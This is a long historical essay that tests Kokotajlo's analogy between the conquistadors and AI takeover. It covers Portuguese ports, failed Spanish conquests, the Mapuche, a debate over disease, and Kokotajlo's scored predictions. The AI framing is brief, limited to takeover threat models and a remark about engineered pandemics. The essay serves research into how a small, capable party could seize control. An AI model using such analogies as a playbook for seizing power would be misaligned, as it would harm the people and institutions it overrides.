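*Myths of military revolution*, an article by Sharman, attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to European deference to powerful non-Western states. The Portuguese fortified the coast, left the interior alone, sent embassies and gifts, and watched their neighbours closely. *Empire of Contingency*, a review in the Asian Review of Books, describes Jorge Flores's history of how Goa managed to spy on the far stronger Mughal Empire.

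This explains the Mughals well, but it works less well for states that did care about the sea. The Mamluks and the Ottomans both sent fleets against the Portuguese, and Calicut fought them on and off for a century. Indifference may also have been partly a judgement about cost. A ruler might sensibly have decided that the sea was not worth his attention if he had to build a new kind of navy to recover some customs revenue.

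Malacca is the hardest case for Sharman. Its sultan lived by maritime trade, and Albuquerque showed him no deference. He drove the sultan out of what had been an independent state, built a castle out of its mosques and governed the city. Kokotajlo was right to make this point to a critic who said that Albuquerque had only taken ports. By any ordinary measure, that was both a conquest and a takeover. Goa, by contrast, was a town that Bijapur could lose without serious harm, and Hormuz kept its king.

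Even the conquest of Malacca was modest in scale. About 2,300 attackers took a city of 100,000, a ratio of roughly 45 inhabitants to each attacker, far below the 10,000 to one that Kokotajlo later mentioned. The sultan's family survived and founded a new state at Johor. RealClearBooks' *Asia Had the Upper Hand* (2019) warns against equating European expansion in Asia with the American conquests, and the warning is fair. The ports show that a small force can seize a valuable place from armed and experienced opponents and keep it for generations, but the Portuguese never used one to take over a large Asian state.

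### Who took the ports away

The Portuguese lost their best harbours in the seventeenth century, mostly to rivals close enough to them in ability to beat them at sea.

| Port | Lost | Who took it | Where the sea power came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | 1622 | Safavid Persia | English East India Company |
| Malacca | 1641 | Dutch East India Company, with Johor | The Dutch fleet |
| Muscat | 1650 | Oman | Little needed, since the Omanis attacked by land |
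| Cochin | 1663 | Dutch East India Company, with Calicut | The Dutch fleet |
| Mombasa | 1698 | Oman | Oman's own navy |

The Safavid shahs of Persia had regarded Hormuz as their tributary before Albuquerque took it, but they had no fleet and did not try to retake it. Shah Abbas recovered the mainland port opposite the island in 1614. He had the army to take the island too, but he needed ships to reach it. The English East India Company wanted to buy Persian silk, and the shah's governor in the south made clear that the trade depended on the Company's help. In 1622 English ships attacked the Portuguese squadron under the fort and carried Persian troops across, and the Persians dug mines beneath the walls. The garrison surrendered after about ten weeks.

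Asian forces had besieged Portuguese Malacca many times without taking it. Sultan Iskandar Muda of Aceh, who ruled from 1607 to 1636, built siege works that a Portuguese writer compared favourably with those of the Romans, but Portuguese relief still came by sea. The Dutch cut off that relief by blockading the strait for years, then besieged the city together with Johor, whose rulers descended from the sultan Albuquerque had expelled. Hunger and disease wore the garrison down, and it surrendered in January 1641.

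The Dutch took Cochin in much the way the Portuguese had gained it, with the help of local allies. They had the support of the Zamorin, Cochin's old enemy, and of a prince from a branch of Cochin's royal family that the Portuguese had kept from the throne. They captured the town in January 1663 and put their own candidate in power. Neither Malacca nor Cochin regained its independence, as the Dutch replaced the Portuguese in both.

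The Dutch probably owed their success against the Portuguese more to greater resources than to modern methods. A seventeenth-century English observer thought the Dutch company could put forty or fifty warships to sea in Asia and 30,000 men ashore, far more than Albuquerque ever had. *Portuguese-Dutch naval war in Asia in the 17th Century* finds only limited support for the view that the Dutch had modern methods and the Portuguese had grown backward after a century of fighting Asian fleets with light, oared boats.

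Oman is the most instructive of the five because a regional power there learned to expel the Portuguese itself. The imams of the Ya'rubi dynasty united the interior, stormed Muscat in 1650 and seized Portuguese ships in its harbour. They built a navy around such ships and raided Portuguese ports from India to East Africa. In 1696, after people in Mombasa had asked for their help, they besieged Fort Jesus, the Portuguese stronghold there. The siege lasted nearly three years, and disease killed most of the garrison before the fort fell. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* uses the Ya'rubi to argue that European technology gave its owners an advantage at sea, but one that others could overcome. Nobody in the region had shown this so thoroughly in the century and a half after the Portuguese first attacked Muscat.

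### Why Goa lasted

Goa stayed Portuguese for 451 years. The town was well placed for defence, on an island between two rivers with forts at the river mouths. It was also the capital of the Estado da Índia, the Portuguese network of forts, ports and fleets, so governors sent help there first when men and money ran short.

Geography alone would not have saved Goa from an army and a fleet that attacked together, but its enemies usually had only one or the other. Bijapur besieged the town for months in 1570 and 1571 with a huge army but could not cut it off from the sea. The Dutch blockaded it repeatedly but had too few soldiers to take it. The two nearly combined around the start of 1654, when a Dutch fleet surrounded Goa and waited for Bijapur's army, which did not come. By the time the army invaded that August, the Dutch had gone. The Portuguese beat it back, and the next year Bijapur's sultan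 conceded that he had gone to war without sufficient reason.

Luck and other people's wars also helped the Portuguese keep Goa. In 1683 the Maratha king Sambhaji, who ruled a new power in western India, nearly took the town but turned back when a Mughal army threatened his own lands. Portugal had allied with England in 1661, and the British later became the strongest naval power on the coast. By then Bombay had taken much of Goa's trade, and few people thought Goa worth a major war.

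In December 1961 independent India attacked Goa by land, sea and air and took it in about two days. Portugal had asked Britain for help under their old alliance, and Britain had refused.

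## Conquests that failed or took generations

Kokotajlo picked three conquests in which the invaders won, so it matters how many other invaders lost. He denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes", pointing out that the two biggest empires in the Americas both fell. When asked about failures after a talk in June 2020 (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*), he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

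At least ten Spanish expeditions around the Caribbean, the Gulf of Mexico and the southeast of what is now the United States ended in retreat or disaster between 1509 and 1561. Farther south, Almagro came back from Chile in 1537 with nothing, and the first settlers of Buenos Aires abandoned it in 1541. Pizarro turned back twice before the voyage that took him to Cajamarca. Many of these men went hungry, often because the local people hid their food and attacked anyone who came looking for it.

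### The Mapuche of Chile

The Mapuche lived south of Santiago in scattered family settlements. They had war leaders but no king, capital or tribute system that a conqueror could take over. Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's officers, invaded their country in 1550 and did well at first. The Mapuche met him in massed battles, where warriors wore striking costumes and sought single combat to show their courage. Disi Pavlic reports in *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* that the Mapuche lost 3,000 men at Andalién. By one historian's estimate, Valdivia had 20,000 people digging gold at Quilacoya within a few months.

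The Mapuche soon changed their methods. In December 1553 Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had served Valdivia as a groom, attacked him at Tucapel with one fresh squadron after another until the Spanish horses tired. Valdivia and all of his roughly 55 Spaniards died. But the Spaniards came back, and for most of the next 45 years they held seven towns south of the Bío-Bío river.

They lost those towns after Mapuche warriors killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, in December 1598. Loyola, who as a young captain had caught Tupac Amaru, the last Inca ruler, had camped at Curalaba without posting a sentry, and the Mapuche attacked while his men slept. *1599, el año en que el reino casi se pierde* (Contreras Cruces, 2024) puts the dead at about 50 soldiers and a couple of hundred indigenous servants and allies. A Spanish soldier who wrote about the attack in 1614 thought the attackers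 were some 150 men who had set out to rob supply convoys and found the camp by chance. Other estimates of their number go as high as 600. A general uprising followed, and within about five years the Spaniards had lost the whole region.

The Mapuche victory at Curalaba was partly luck, but the Spanish position had been weak for years. According to Contreras Cruces, the governor could gather only 400 or 500 armed men for a campaign, with up to 1,000 indigenous allies. They fought in spring and summer, because horses and baggage could not get through the soft ground and dense forest in the rainy months. Landowners resented being called away in summer, when they had to harvest wheat and slaughter cattle. Manco Inca had faced a similar problem in Peru, where he lost his army to the planting season. Soldiers recruited in Peru for Chile received a year or two of pay in advance and little afterwards,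 and one governor complained that they were trading their clothes and weapons for food.

The Crown legalised the enslavement of rebels, built a line of forts along the Bío-Bío and created a paid army of 2,000 men. According to Disi Pavlic, this was the only permanent army in Spanish America. The annual subsidy for the war rose from 82,500 pesos in 1600 to 293,000 in 1606 and stayed there for the rest of the century. Chile was too poor to justify the expense by itself, but a foreign enemy could have used it as a base for attacking Peru.

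Against the Mapuche, the Spaniards lacked several of the advantages Pizarro had had. No Mapuche leader could order the others to stop fighting, and the Mapuche had no capital like Cuzco to occupy. The Spaniards found allies, but most of them deserted during the rising or were killed by other Mapuche. By 1598 the Spaniards had also lost the advantage of surprise.

Disease did not enable the Spanish to conquer the Mapuche either. Disi Pavlic cites one estimate that epidemics killed up to 80% of the Mapuche, and another that their numbers fell from a million to fewer than 150,000, a loss of more than 85%. Both estimates are uncertain, but either loss would be as bad as any the Mexica or the Inca suffered during their wars with Spain.

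### What horses changed

The Mapuche began with captured horses, and many more ran wild in the southern forests and on the pampas, the grasslands east of the Andes. *Kawellu cultura ecuestre mapuche* (Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino) describes how the Mapuche obtained these animals through alliances with mountain and pampas peoples, then tamed and traded them. *Rebel Horsemen of the Americas* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) says that the Pehuenche, who lived in the mountain passes, sent huge numbers of horses back across the Andes to the Mapuche cavalry. Chiefs also measured their prestige by their herds, and a chief's family buried the remains of his best warhorse with him.

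Once they could ride, the Mapuche could hit a settlement and leave before its defenders gathered, as Spanish horsemen had done around Cuzco in 1536. They could also take their families out of reach. Spanish columns burned crops to starve them, so the Mapuche planted small plots in remote valleys, kept more livestock, and replaced some of their maize with wheat, a Spanish import that ripened sooner. They built forts and sometimes hid under loads of hay to get into Spanish ones. Their trade and raids eventually reached across the Andes, and the raids threatened settlements as far away as Córdoba and Buenos Aires. The Spaniards in Chile traded them liquor and manufactured goods for the animals they stole.

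Horses were an unusually easy technology to take over because a few captured mares can become a herd, whereas a captured cannon is useless without powder, as the Mexica found. Taking them over still required time. The Mapuche had almost fifty years between Valdivia's invasion and the rising of 1598. The Mexica had about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital, and Manco had three and a half between Cajamarca and his siege of Cuzco. A quick conquest denies the defenders time to catch up, which may be the best argument that speed mattered in Mexico and Peru.

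### The treaty of 1641

In January 1641 the governor of Chile, the Marquis of Baides, met Mapuche chiefs at Quilín and made peace. According to Americas Quarterly, the Spanish Crown officially recognized the Mapuche as an independent people, which it never did for any other indigenous group. The historian José Bengoa regards the peace as an agreement between sovereign nations, and notes that it is the only treaty with an indigenous people of Latin America in an official-looking 1740 collection of Spain's treaties.

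*El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641* (Machuca-Sierra and Gloël, 2025) compares the Quilín agreement with the others the Spanish and the Mapuche made from 1593 to 1647, and finds the same terms throughout. The chiefs accepted the king as their lord and promised to obey him. None of the texts explicitly recognised Mapuche sovereignty. The text of the Quilín agreement therefore looks more like a submission than a recognition of independence.

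Their case about the wording is strong, but the wording is weak evidence of who governed. In 1593 chiefs promised obedience to Óñez de Loyola, on condition that his people did not mistreat them or force them to work in the gold mines. Five years later the Mapuche killed him. The texts were also Spanish documents, and the chiefs may have understood them quite differently. Peace after 1641 was intermittent, with a major rising in 1655, but most of the land south of the Bío-Bío remained outside Spanish control. The armies of Chile and Argentina conquered it in 1883, more than sixty years after Spain lost Chile.

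### Yucatán and the last Maya kingdom

The Spaniards took twenty years to conquer Yucatán. When Francisco de Montejo landed there in 1527 with a few hundred men, the peninsula had about sixteen independent Maya provinces, the remains of a league that had broken up in the previous century. The coastal Maya had already fought Spaniards in 1517, when they killed about half of a party of 110 that had stopped for water. The party's captain later died of his wounds.

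Disease, hunger and fighting wore down Montejo's first expedition. On the second, in the early 1530s, his son founded a town among the ruins of Chichén Itzá, but the Maya besieged it and the Spaniards escaped at night. Then news of Atahualpa's gold arrived, and Montejo's men began leaving for Peru. The younger Montejo tried again in 1540. He founded Mérida in January 1542 and soon had the support of the Xiu, a ruling family in a bitter feud with the neighbouring Cocom. The eastern provinces revolted in 1546, and the Spaniards defeated them the next year.

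The Spaniards could exploit hostility between neighbouring provinces in Yucatán, much as they had exploited local hostilities in Mexico. But defeating one province gave them only that province, and Yucatán had no gold or silver to attract reinforcements. Montejo succeeded partly because he and his family kept trying.

The Itza, another Maya people, held out far to the south around Lake Petén Itzá in what is now northern Guatemala. They had a king and a capital, Nojpetén, on an island in the lake. Cortés passed through in 1525 on his way to Honduras. For the next 170 years, forest, distance and bad roads protected the kingdom. The Itza sent away or killed the missionaries who occasionally came.

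In the 1690s the governor of Yucatán, Martín de Ursúa, had a road cut through the forest and an armed galley built on the lake shore. The Itza king offered to submit, but rival nobles opposed him. On 13 March 1697 Ursúa crossed the lake with just over 100 soldiers and took Nojpetén in a morning. The Spaniards had never before brought enough men and a suitable boat to the lake at the same time. Most of the inhabitants fled, and the Spaniards took years longer to control the surrounding country.

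### The Chichimeca war

Nahuatl speakers used the name Chichimeca for several peoples of the dry country north of central Mexico, most of them nomadic hunter-gatherers. Spain had little interest in their land until prospectors found silver at Zacatecas in 1546. The road from the mines to Mexico City ran through their hunting grounds, and Chichimeca bands began attacking the wagons in about 1550.

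The Chichimecas were superb archers who broke up into small groups after a raid. Spanish patrols had no town to burn and no stores to seize. The viceroys built forts along the road to the Zacatecas silver mines, provided escorts and eventually declared a war of "fire and blood". They also let soldiers sell their captives as slaves, which gave badly paid troops a reason to attack peaceful bands and keep the war going. The bands learned to ride stolen horses, and after more than thirty years the road was no safer.

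In the late 1580s a new viceroy, the Marquis of Villamanrique, banned the slave raids, withdrew many of the soldiers and offered the bands food, cloth and tools if they would settle near the road. Miguel Caldera, a captain whose mother was probably Chichimeca, negotiated many of the agreements. In 1591 the next viceroy sent about 400 Tlaxcalan families north to live and farm beside the bands that had settled, in return for privileges including freedom from tribute. By then most of the fighting had stopped.

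Spain failed to defeat the Chichimeca in war but secured the silver road by buying peace, which probably cost less than the fighting had. Over the following generations, many Chichimeca groups disappeared as separate peoples through disease, mission life and intermarriage. This was a takeover if the term includes gaining control by political means.

### De Soto and the other Florida expeditions

Three Spanish expeditions failed in Florida, which to the Spaniards meant most of the American southeast. Juan Ponce de León tried to settle it in 1521 with about 200 people, but the Calusa of the Gulf coast fatally wounded him. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 colonists to the Atlantic coast in 1526. He died there, and only about 150 returned. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched some 300 men inland in 1528. Four survivors eventually reached Mexico.

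Hernando de Soto's expedition is the most useful case for Kokotajlo's argument, because de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He landed in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, a much larger force than Pizarro had taken to Cajamarca. He also used Pizarro's method, seizing the ruler of one chiefdom after another and demanding food and porters in exchange for the ruler's safety. This often worked, but only as far as that ruler's authority extended, which might be a few days' march. At Mabila, in what is now Alabama, a captive chief led him into an ambush in which the Spaniards lost much of their baggage. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half his army reached Mexico the following year.

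His men were better equipped than their opponents, and he was as experienced as any commander alive, but there was no empire for them to capture. The fifth expedition, in 1559, lost most of its ships and supplies to a hurricane, and Spain did not gain a lasting foothold until 1565, at St Augustine.

### Strong states in Asia and Africa

The Portuguese began fortifying an anchorage near Canton without permission, and the sultan they had expelled from Malacca complained to the Ming court. A provincial fleet drove them away in 1521 and beat a second squadron in 1522, after which the Ming copied the Portuguese breech-loading guns. The Portuguese had few ships, a small technical lead and no discontented local ruler to work with. They were probably trying to establish a trading fort rather than conquer China. From about 1557 they lived at Macau with Chinese consent and paid rent.

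In 1576 Francisco de Sande, the Spanish governor in Manila, proposed to conquer China with 4,000 to 6,000 men, and Philip II told him to stay on good terms with the Chinese. Ten years later an assembly in Manila asked for 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers from Europe for the same purpose, to fight beside Japanese and Filipino auxiliaries. Philip did not send them. Like Cortés's plan, this one relied on local help and better weapons, but no Chinese faction was ready to take part.

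In Morocco, King Sebastian of Portugal had a local partner, a deposed sultan who wanted his throne back but had few followers left. Sebastian invaded in 1578 with at least 17,000 men. At Alcácer Quibir, a larger army with plenty of guns and excellent cavalry destroyed his. The reigning sultan, already very ill, died during the battle, but his officers concealed his death and his brother succeeded him that day. Sebastian also died, but he had no son, and Portugal lost its independence within two years when Philip II of Spain took its throne.

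Kandy, a kingdom in the hills of Ceylon, destroyed Portuguese armies in 1594, 1630 and 1638. Most of the men in these armies were local soldiers, and each time many of them changed sides. In 1594 the Portuguese brought a Kandyan princess to put on the throne, but then killed their most powerful Sinhalese ally on suspicion of treachery, and his followers deserted. On the steep forest paths, the remaining Portuguese could hardly use their firepower or escape. Cortés had depended just as heavily on allies, but the Tlaxcalans stayed with him when he was losing.

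### Can anyone work out a success rate?

The table includes five successful conquests besides the famous ones, because listing only failures would be as misleading as listing only successes. Most of the numbers are rough.

| Attempt | Iberian force | Opponent | Outcome | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary Islands, 1402–1496 | Small parties at first; over 1,000 for Tenerife | Island peoples without metal | Conquered | 94 |
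| K'iche' Maya of Guatemala, 1524 | About 450, with thousands of Mexican allies | A kingdom with a capital | Conquered | Less than 1 |
| Muisca of Colombia, 1537–1539 | About 170 survivors of some 800 | Two main rulers and several lesser ones | Conquered | About 2 |
| Yucatán, 1527–1547 | A few hundred in each of three campaigns | About sixteen provinces | Conquered | 20 |
| Itza, 1697 | Just over 100 in the final attack | An island kingdom | Conquered | 155 after the founding of Mérida |
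| Chichimeca, 1550–1590 | Small garrisons and escorts | Mobile bands | Peace through gifts and settlement | 40 |
| Florida, 1521–1561 | 200 to 1,500 people in each expedition | Many chiefdoms | Five failures | 44 to a lasting foothold |
| Mapuche, from 1550 | 400–500 per campaign; later 2,000 paid soldiers | Allied local groups | Spaniards lost the south by 1604 | Spain never succeeded |
| Chinese coast, 1521–1522 | Two small squadrons | A Ming provincial fleet | Defeat | Never |
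| Morocco, 1578 | At least 17,000 | A state with guns and cavalry | Defeat | Never |
| Kandy, 1594–1638 | Three armies, mostly of local soldiers | A hill kingdom | Defeat | Never |

The list is enough to reject the claim that failures were few. It also weakens Kokotajlo's explanation of where the conquerors got their skill. The Canary Islands did give the Spanish practice for the Americas, as he says, but Europeans took most of a century to conquer them. As late as 1494, the people of Tenerife destroyed most of an invading army.

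His narrower claim holds up better. Spain attacked two great American empires, and both fell. But two is a very small sample, and Cortés and Pizarro each nearly failed.

Dividing the successes by the total would not give a true success rate, because the count depends on what counts as an attempt, the date and the goal. Yucatán is one success out of one if counted by region, but one out of three if counted by campaign. Chile looked like a success in 1590 and a failure in 1604, and the Chichimeca war is hard to classify as either. Expeditions that vanished and small slaving raids that went wrong may have left no record. Plans that looked hopeless, like Manila's, often never led to an expedition, so the success rate among actual attempts is higher than it would have been for randomly chosen targets.

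The attempts were also not independent. De Soto went to Florida because Pizarro had become rich in Peru, and Montejo's men deserted to Peru for the same reason.

A low success rate would not have made a region safe. Captains usually raised their own money, so the Crown lost little when they failed, and someone else could try. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. Real attempts were not independent, because both sides learned from earlier ones. Montejo's family got better at invading Yucatán, and the Mapuche got better at defeating Spaniards.

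### Did empires fall faster because they were centralised?

The Aztec Empire fell in about two years, and Cuzco fell a year after Cajamarca. The Mapuche and the Chichimeca, who had no central government, held out for decades or longer. According to what Disi Pavlic calls the classical argument, hierarchical societies are easier to conquer because an invader can kill, buy off or absorb the people at the top. A ruler can also surrender on behalf of everyone, and his subjects are used to paying tribute. The historian Sergio Villalobos said that in southern Chile "there was no one to trust or negotiate with".

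The Maya groups provide something close to a controlled comparison, because they shared much of their culture and faced similar invaders. Cortés sent Pedro de Alvarado south, and he reached the K'iche' kingdom in 1524. Its rulers invited him into their capital, and he burned them alive and then burned the city. The kingdom fell within months, while the divided provinces of Yucatán held out for twenty years. But Alvarado's quick victory was only over the K'iche'. The neighbouring Kaqchikel, who had been his allies, turned against him in 1524 and fought until 1530.

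Disi Pavlic finds the lack of a central government an insufficient explanation, because most societies without one did not hold out as the Mapuche did. The Taíno of Hispaniola, for example, had several chiefdoms, and the Spaniards subdued them in about ten years. He argues that the Mapuche held out because they took up guerrilla war and the Spaniards, who could not tell fighters from other people, enslaved and killed both, which drove the whole society into the resistance. Others stress the regional alliances through which Mapuche groups fought together. On that view, the Mapuche benefited from being able to combine for a war without depending on any one leader, rather than from simply being divided.

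Mexico doesn't fit the theory well either. The Mexica replaced Moctezuma almost at once and fought on, and Cortés had his opportunity because the empire controlled its tributaries only loosely. Peru is the better example of a ruler's capture stopping an army, but even there Manco later went to war against the Spanish.

Morocco, Kandy and Ming China had kings or emperors too, and all of them beat their invaders. The Itza kingdom lasted until 1697 because its capital was hard to reach, though a hundred men could take the city in a morning. Wealth also complicates the comparison. The Aztec and Inca empires were rich, so Spaniards kept arriving to complete the conquests, while Araucanía and Yucatán had much less to offer.

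Centralisation probably made conquest faster once the invaders had reached the ruler and found people willing to replace him. There is much less evidence that it made them likely to get that far.

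## What explains the conquests

Disease alone doesn't explain which conquests succeeded and which failed. Epidemics may have killed as many as 80% of the Mapuche, who kept their independence, while Malacca fell to the Portuguese without any epidemic. No other single cause explains the outcomes much better. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Restall offers five factors that worked together and puts epidemic disease first. ICT, a news site, reports that his explanation also includes Spanish steel and political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico.

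The table gives the status of six proposed causes in five episodes that the Iberians won. Peru appears twice because capturing Atahualpa and keeping Cuzco were different problems.

| Cause | Mexico, 1519–1521 | Cajamarca, 1532 | Cuzco, 1533–1537 | Goa, 1510 | Malacca, 1511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local allies | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present |
| Epidemic | Present from autumn 1520 | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Absent |
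| Succession dispute | Present in Texcoco | Present | Present | Absent, though a boy had just inherited | Absent |
| Technical edge | Present | Present | Present on flat ground | Present at sea, disputed on land | Present at sea, disputed on land |
| Experience of earlier conquests | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Reinforcements | Present | Absent on the day | Present | Present | Absent during the attack |

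Historians disagree about which disease caused the epidemic in Peru and how many people it killed. Sources also disagree about whether Pizarro had allies at Cajamarca. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, says he had none. Fourie, in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*, says he allied on the way there with smaller groups who resented Atahualpa. No allied army fought in the square, so both could be right if these groups only let him pass or fed his men.

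The Portuguese took Malacca without the help of an epidemic or a succession dispute, so neither was necessary for conquest in general, though either may have been necessary elsewhere. Pizarro seized Atahualpa, and Albuquerque stormed Malacca, without fresh troops arriving during the attack. To hold what they had taken, however, the Spanish garrison of Cuzco needed Spaniards from elsewhere, and the Portuguese forts needed relief by sea.

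Nearly every conquest required local allies. Cajamarca is the only plausible exception, and within a year Pizarro was marching on Cuzco with thousands of Andean allies. The Portuguese won tribute at Hormuz in 1507 without local help, but they had to leave within months.

The Spanish and Portuguese had some technical advantage and some experience in every conquest. Both may have been necessary, but this doesn't prove that they were, and they weren't sufficient. De Soto had horses, steel and experience from Cajamarca, but he died beside the Mississippi without conquering any territory.

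Cortés could not have besieged Tenochtitlan without allies, and probably not without the brigantines or the men he took over from Narváez. The Spaniards defending Cuzco needed their horses. It is much harder to say whether Cortés also needed smallpox, and the longest argument over Kokotajlo's essay was about that question.

### Barnett's case for disease

Matthew Barnett, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, disagreed with it about the main cause. From his reading of Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond and the journalist Charles Mann, he concluded that historians agreed disease was the main reason for the conquests, and that technology and strategy had little to do with them. He cited estimates that Old World diseases killed 90 to 95% of the native population of the Americas. He wrote that Cortés returned to find the Mexica chain of command in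 ruins and then won easily. In Peru, smallpox killed Huayna Capac and his heir, set off the civil war, and within a few years killed 60 to 90% of the population.

Barnett also pointed out that many African societies had technology no more advanced than that of the Mexica and the Inca, yet Europeans conquered most of them only in the late nineteenth century. He thought this was because Africans were immune to the diseases that had killed so many Indigenous Americans.

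Some specialists would agree with him about the Americas. Cook argues in *Born to Die* (1998) that a few hundred Europeans destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires mainly with diseases they didn't know they were carrying.

Kokotajlo answered that disease could not be the main explanation for the whole pattern, because it had played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also thought disease made little difference to the odds. He had claimed that a force with a small advantage could take a region 10,000 times its size. If disease had destroyed nine tenths of the region's strength, the force had still taken a region 1,000 times its size, which he found almost as remarkable. He added that smallpox had killed people on both sides, since most of Cortés's army was indigenous.

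He also argued that Africa was not evidence against his view if tropical disease had kept Europeans out. It would have been evidence against him if healthy Europeans had invaded with the same advantages and lost.

Barnett replied that when a society loses 90% of its people, its chain of command fails and it stops being a civilisation in any useful sense, rather than carrying on as a smaller version of itself. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had died. Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought the Inca would still have lacked the technology and experience.

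Kokotajlo and Barnett both accepted a reader's summary of their disagreement. Kokotajlo thought a society that lost 90% of its population lost about 90% of its power, while Barnett thought it lost something like 99.9%, mostly because the survivors could no longer coordinate.

Barnett also objected to the qualification Kokotajlo had added for "times of chaos & disruption". With it, he said, the essay claimed only that an organised group can take over a society already in complete disarray, which is hardly surprising. He added that if disease had caused the disarray, people worried about AI should study engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that pandemics deserved study but thought the necessary disarray was common. Cortés and Pizarro, he argued, needed local factions willing to help them overthrow the ruling power, and ordinary civil wars and rebellions regularly produce such factions.

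### Checking the argument against the dates

The two men spent much of this exchange discussing a death toll that nobody has established for those years. McCaa puts deaths in the Mexican epidemic of 1520 at between a tenth and a half of the population. Figures like 90% describe the decline over several generations of repeated epidemics and colonial rule. Kokotajlo later noticed this and suggested about 50%.

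Hoffman argues that much of the long, 90% decline in population resulted from the conquest, so that part can't also have caused it. He cites a demographic analysis in which a population hit by a new disease normally recovers, even if the epidemics return. In his account, the Spanish conquest prevented recovery because people fled the fighting, survivors had to work for Europeans far from home and couldn't feed their families, and conquerors took women into their households.

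Barnett's claim about collapse is also wrong for the time of the conquests. After the epidemic, the Mexica held out against a siege for almost three months. Atahualpa had about 40,000 soldiers near Cajamarca, and Manco raised at least 100,000 four years later. These states had suffered badly, but they could still raise, feed and command armies.

A weaker version of his point is still right, because smallpox killed rulers, including Cuitlahuac, and was probably one reason Texcoco did not resist. The towns around the lake treated Cortés differently after the epidemic, so Kokotajlo was wrong about them when he said that he could see no important difference in how people treated Cortés before and after it.

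Cortés made considerable progress before smallpox arrived. By the summer of 1520 he had allied with Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and absorbed the army of Narváez. But he had also fought the Mexica once for control of their capital, without an epidemic to help him, and lost. His early progress shows that he could win allies and survive without smallpox, but not that he could take the city.

The Spaniards never fought everyone in the region alone. They fought as part of one coalition against another, and deaths spread evenly across both barely change the odds between them. This is a better reason to doubt that the number of deaths decided the war than the one Kokotajlo gave, though his arithmetic is correct.

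Kokotajlo's point about the Portuguese is also true, but Barnett had a good answer, which was that the absence of an epidemic could explain why they took ports while the Spaniards took empires. The failures in Morocco, Kandy and China fit this explanation. Kokotajlo replied that Europeans did eventually conquer India. Barnett objected that this was centuries later, when Europeans had a large technological lead and came with vast fleets. Kokotajlo then cited the Battle of Plassey in 1757, where a heavily outnumbered British East India Company army won the Company its first major territory. He guessed that the Company's technical lead there was smaller than Cortés's had been. Plassey is an awkward example, since the Company had secretly arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's leading commanders, to hold his troops back.

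Comparing America with Asia can't isolate the effect of disease, because Asian armies, unlike those in America, had steel, horses and guns. The Mapuche case partly separates these causes. The Mapuche may have lost as large a share of their people to disease as anyone in Mexico or Peru, but they had decades to adopt horses and new tactics, and they drove the Spaniards out. This is only one case, but it suggests that disease helped invaders most where they also had a military advantage.

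Kokotajlo later wrote that the objection about disease "seems to have been pretty wrong". The Inca and Mexica states had not ceased to function, so that part of the objection was wrong, but it remains an open question whether Cortés could have won by August 1521 without smallpox.

### The predictions Kokotajlo made before reading Prescott

After the essay attracted attention, Kokotajlo read Prescott's 1,400 pages on Mexico and Peru. Before starting, he posted predictions about what he would find, so that he couldn't persuade himself afterwards that the facts had supported him all along. He scored the predictions when he finished the book.

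| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, possibly more than 50% |
| Some text will show disease helping the Spaniards to keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Cortés knew more about earlier encounters than the Mexica leaders did | 90% | Probably, but by less than he expected |
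| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| In order of importance in Mexico: armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly through smaller armies and the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro based his strategy on what Cortés had done | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
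| The Inca knew nothing of the fall of the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

He made a few more predictions without saying how confident he was. He expected guns to matter little in Mexico, and concluded that this was true of hand-held guns but that cannon had been useful for knocking down fortifications. He also expected to find at least three serious mistakes that the Inca would have avoided had they known about Mexico. He found that they had let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into an ambush, and obeyed their captive emperor while the Spaniards stalled.

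Kokotajlo posted his predictions in advance, which is a good habit, and he recorded some misses. But most of these predictions were about what he would conclude, and he was the only judge. A reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Kokotajlo also admitted that he might have forgotten the prediction about disease and later control by the time he reached the relevant chapters.

The "unclear" result is the most interesting. Kokotajlo's essay had explained the conquests by technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. Prescott admired Cortés, so his book should have been the easiest place to find that cunning. But after reading it, Kokotajlo was impressed by how well the Mexica had gathered intelligence, and unsure whether their decisions had been unreasonable given what they knew.

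His score for the prediction about Cortés's chances without smallpox is also doubtful, because it relied on the story of Moctezuma's early arrest. If Brooks and Townsend are right to reject that story, the prediction was unresolved at best.

Another reader had warned Kokotajlo that a book as old as Prescott's was a poor guide, and recommended Restall and Sharman among others. Kokotajlo replied that the newer books seemed more tendentious, while Prescott was at least trying to recount events. He has a point, since Restall does write to refute a list of myths. But a narrative that follows the conquerors' own reports also favors their view of events, whether or not its author means it to. Kokotajlo also named Mann's *1493* and a history of Portugal's expansion whose title he couldn't remember, and said he had read *1491* and *1492* too. None of these appears to be a modern history of the war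 in Mexico.

### The gap in experience

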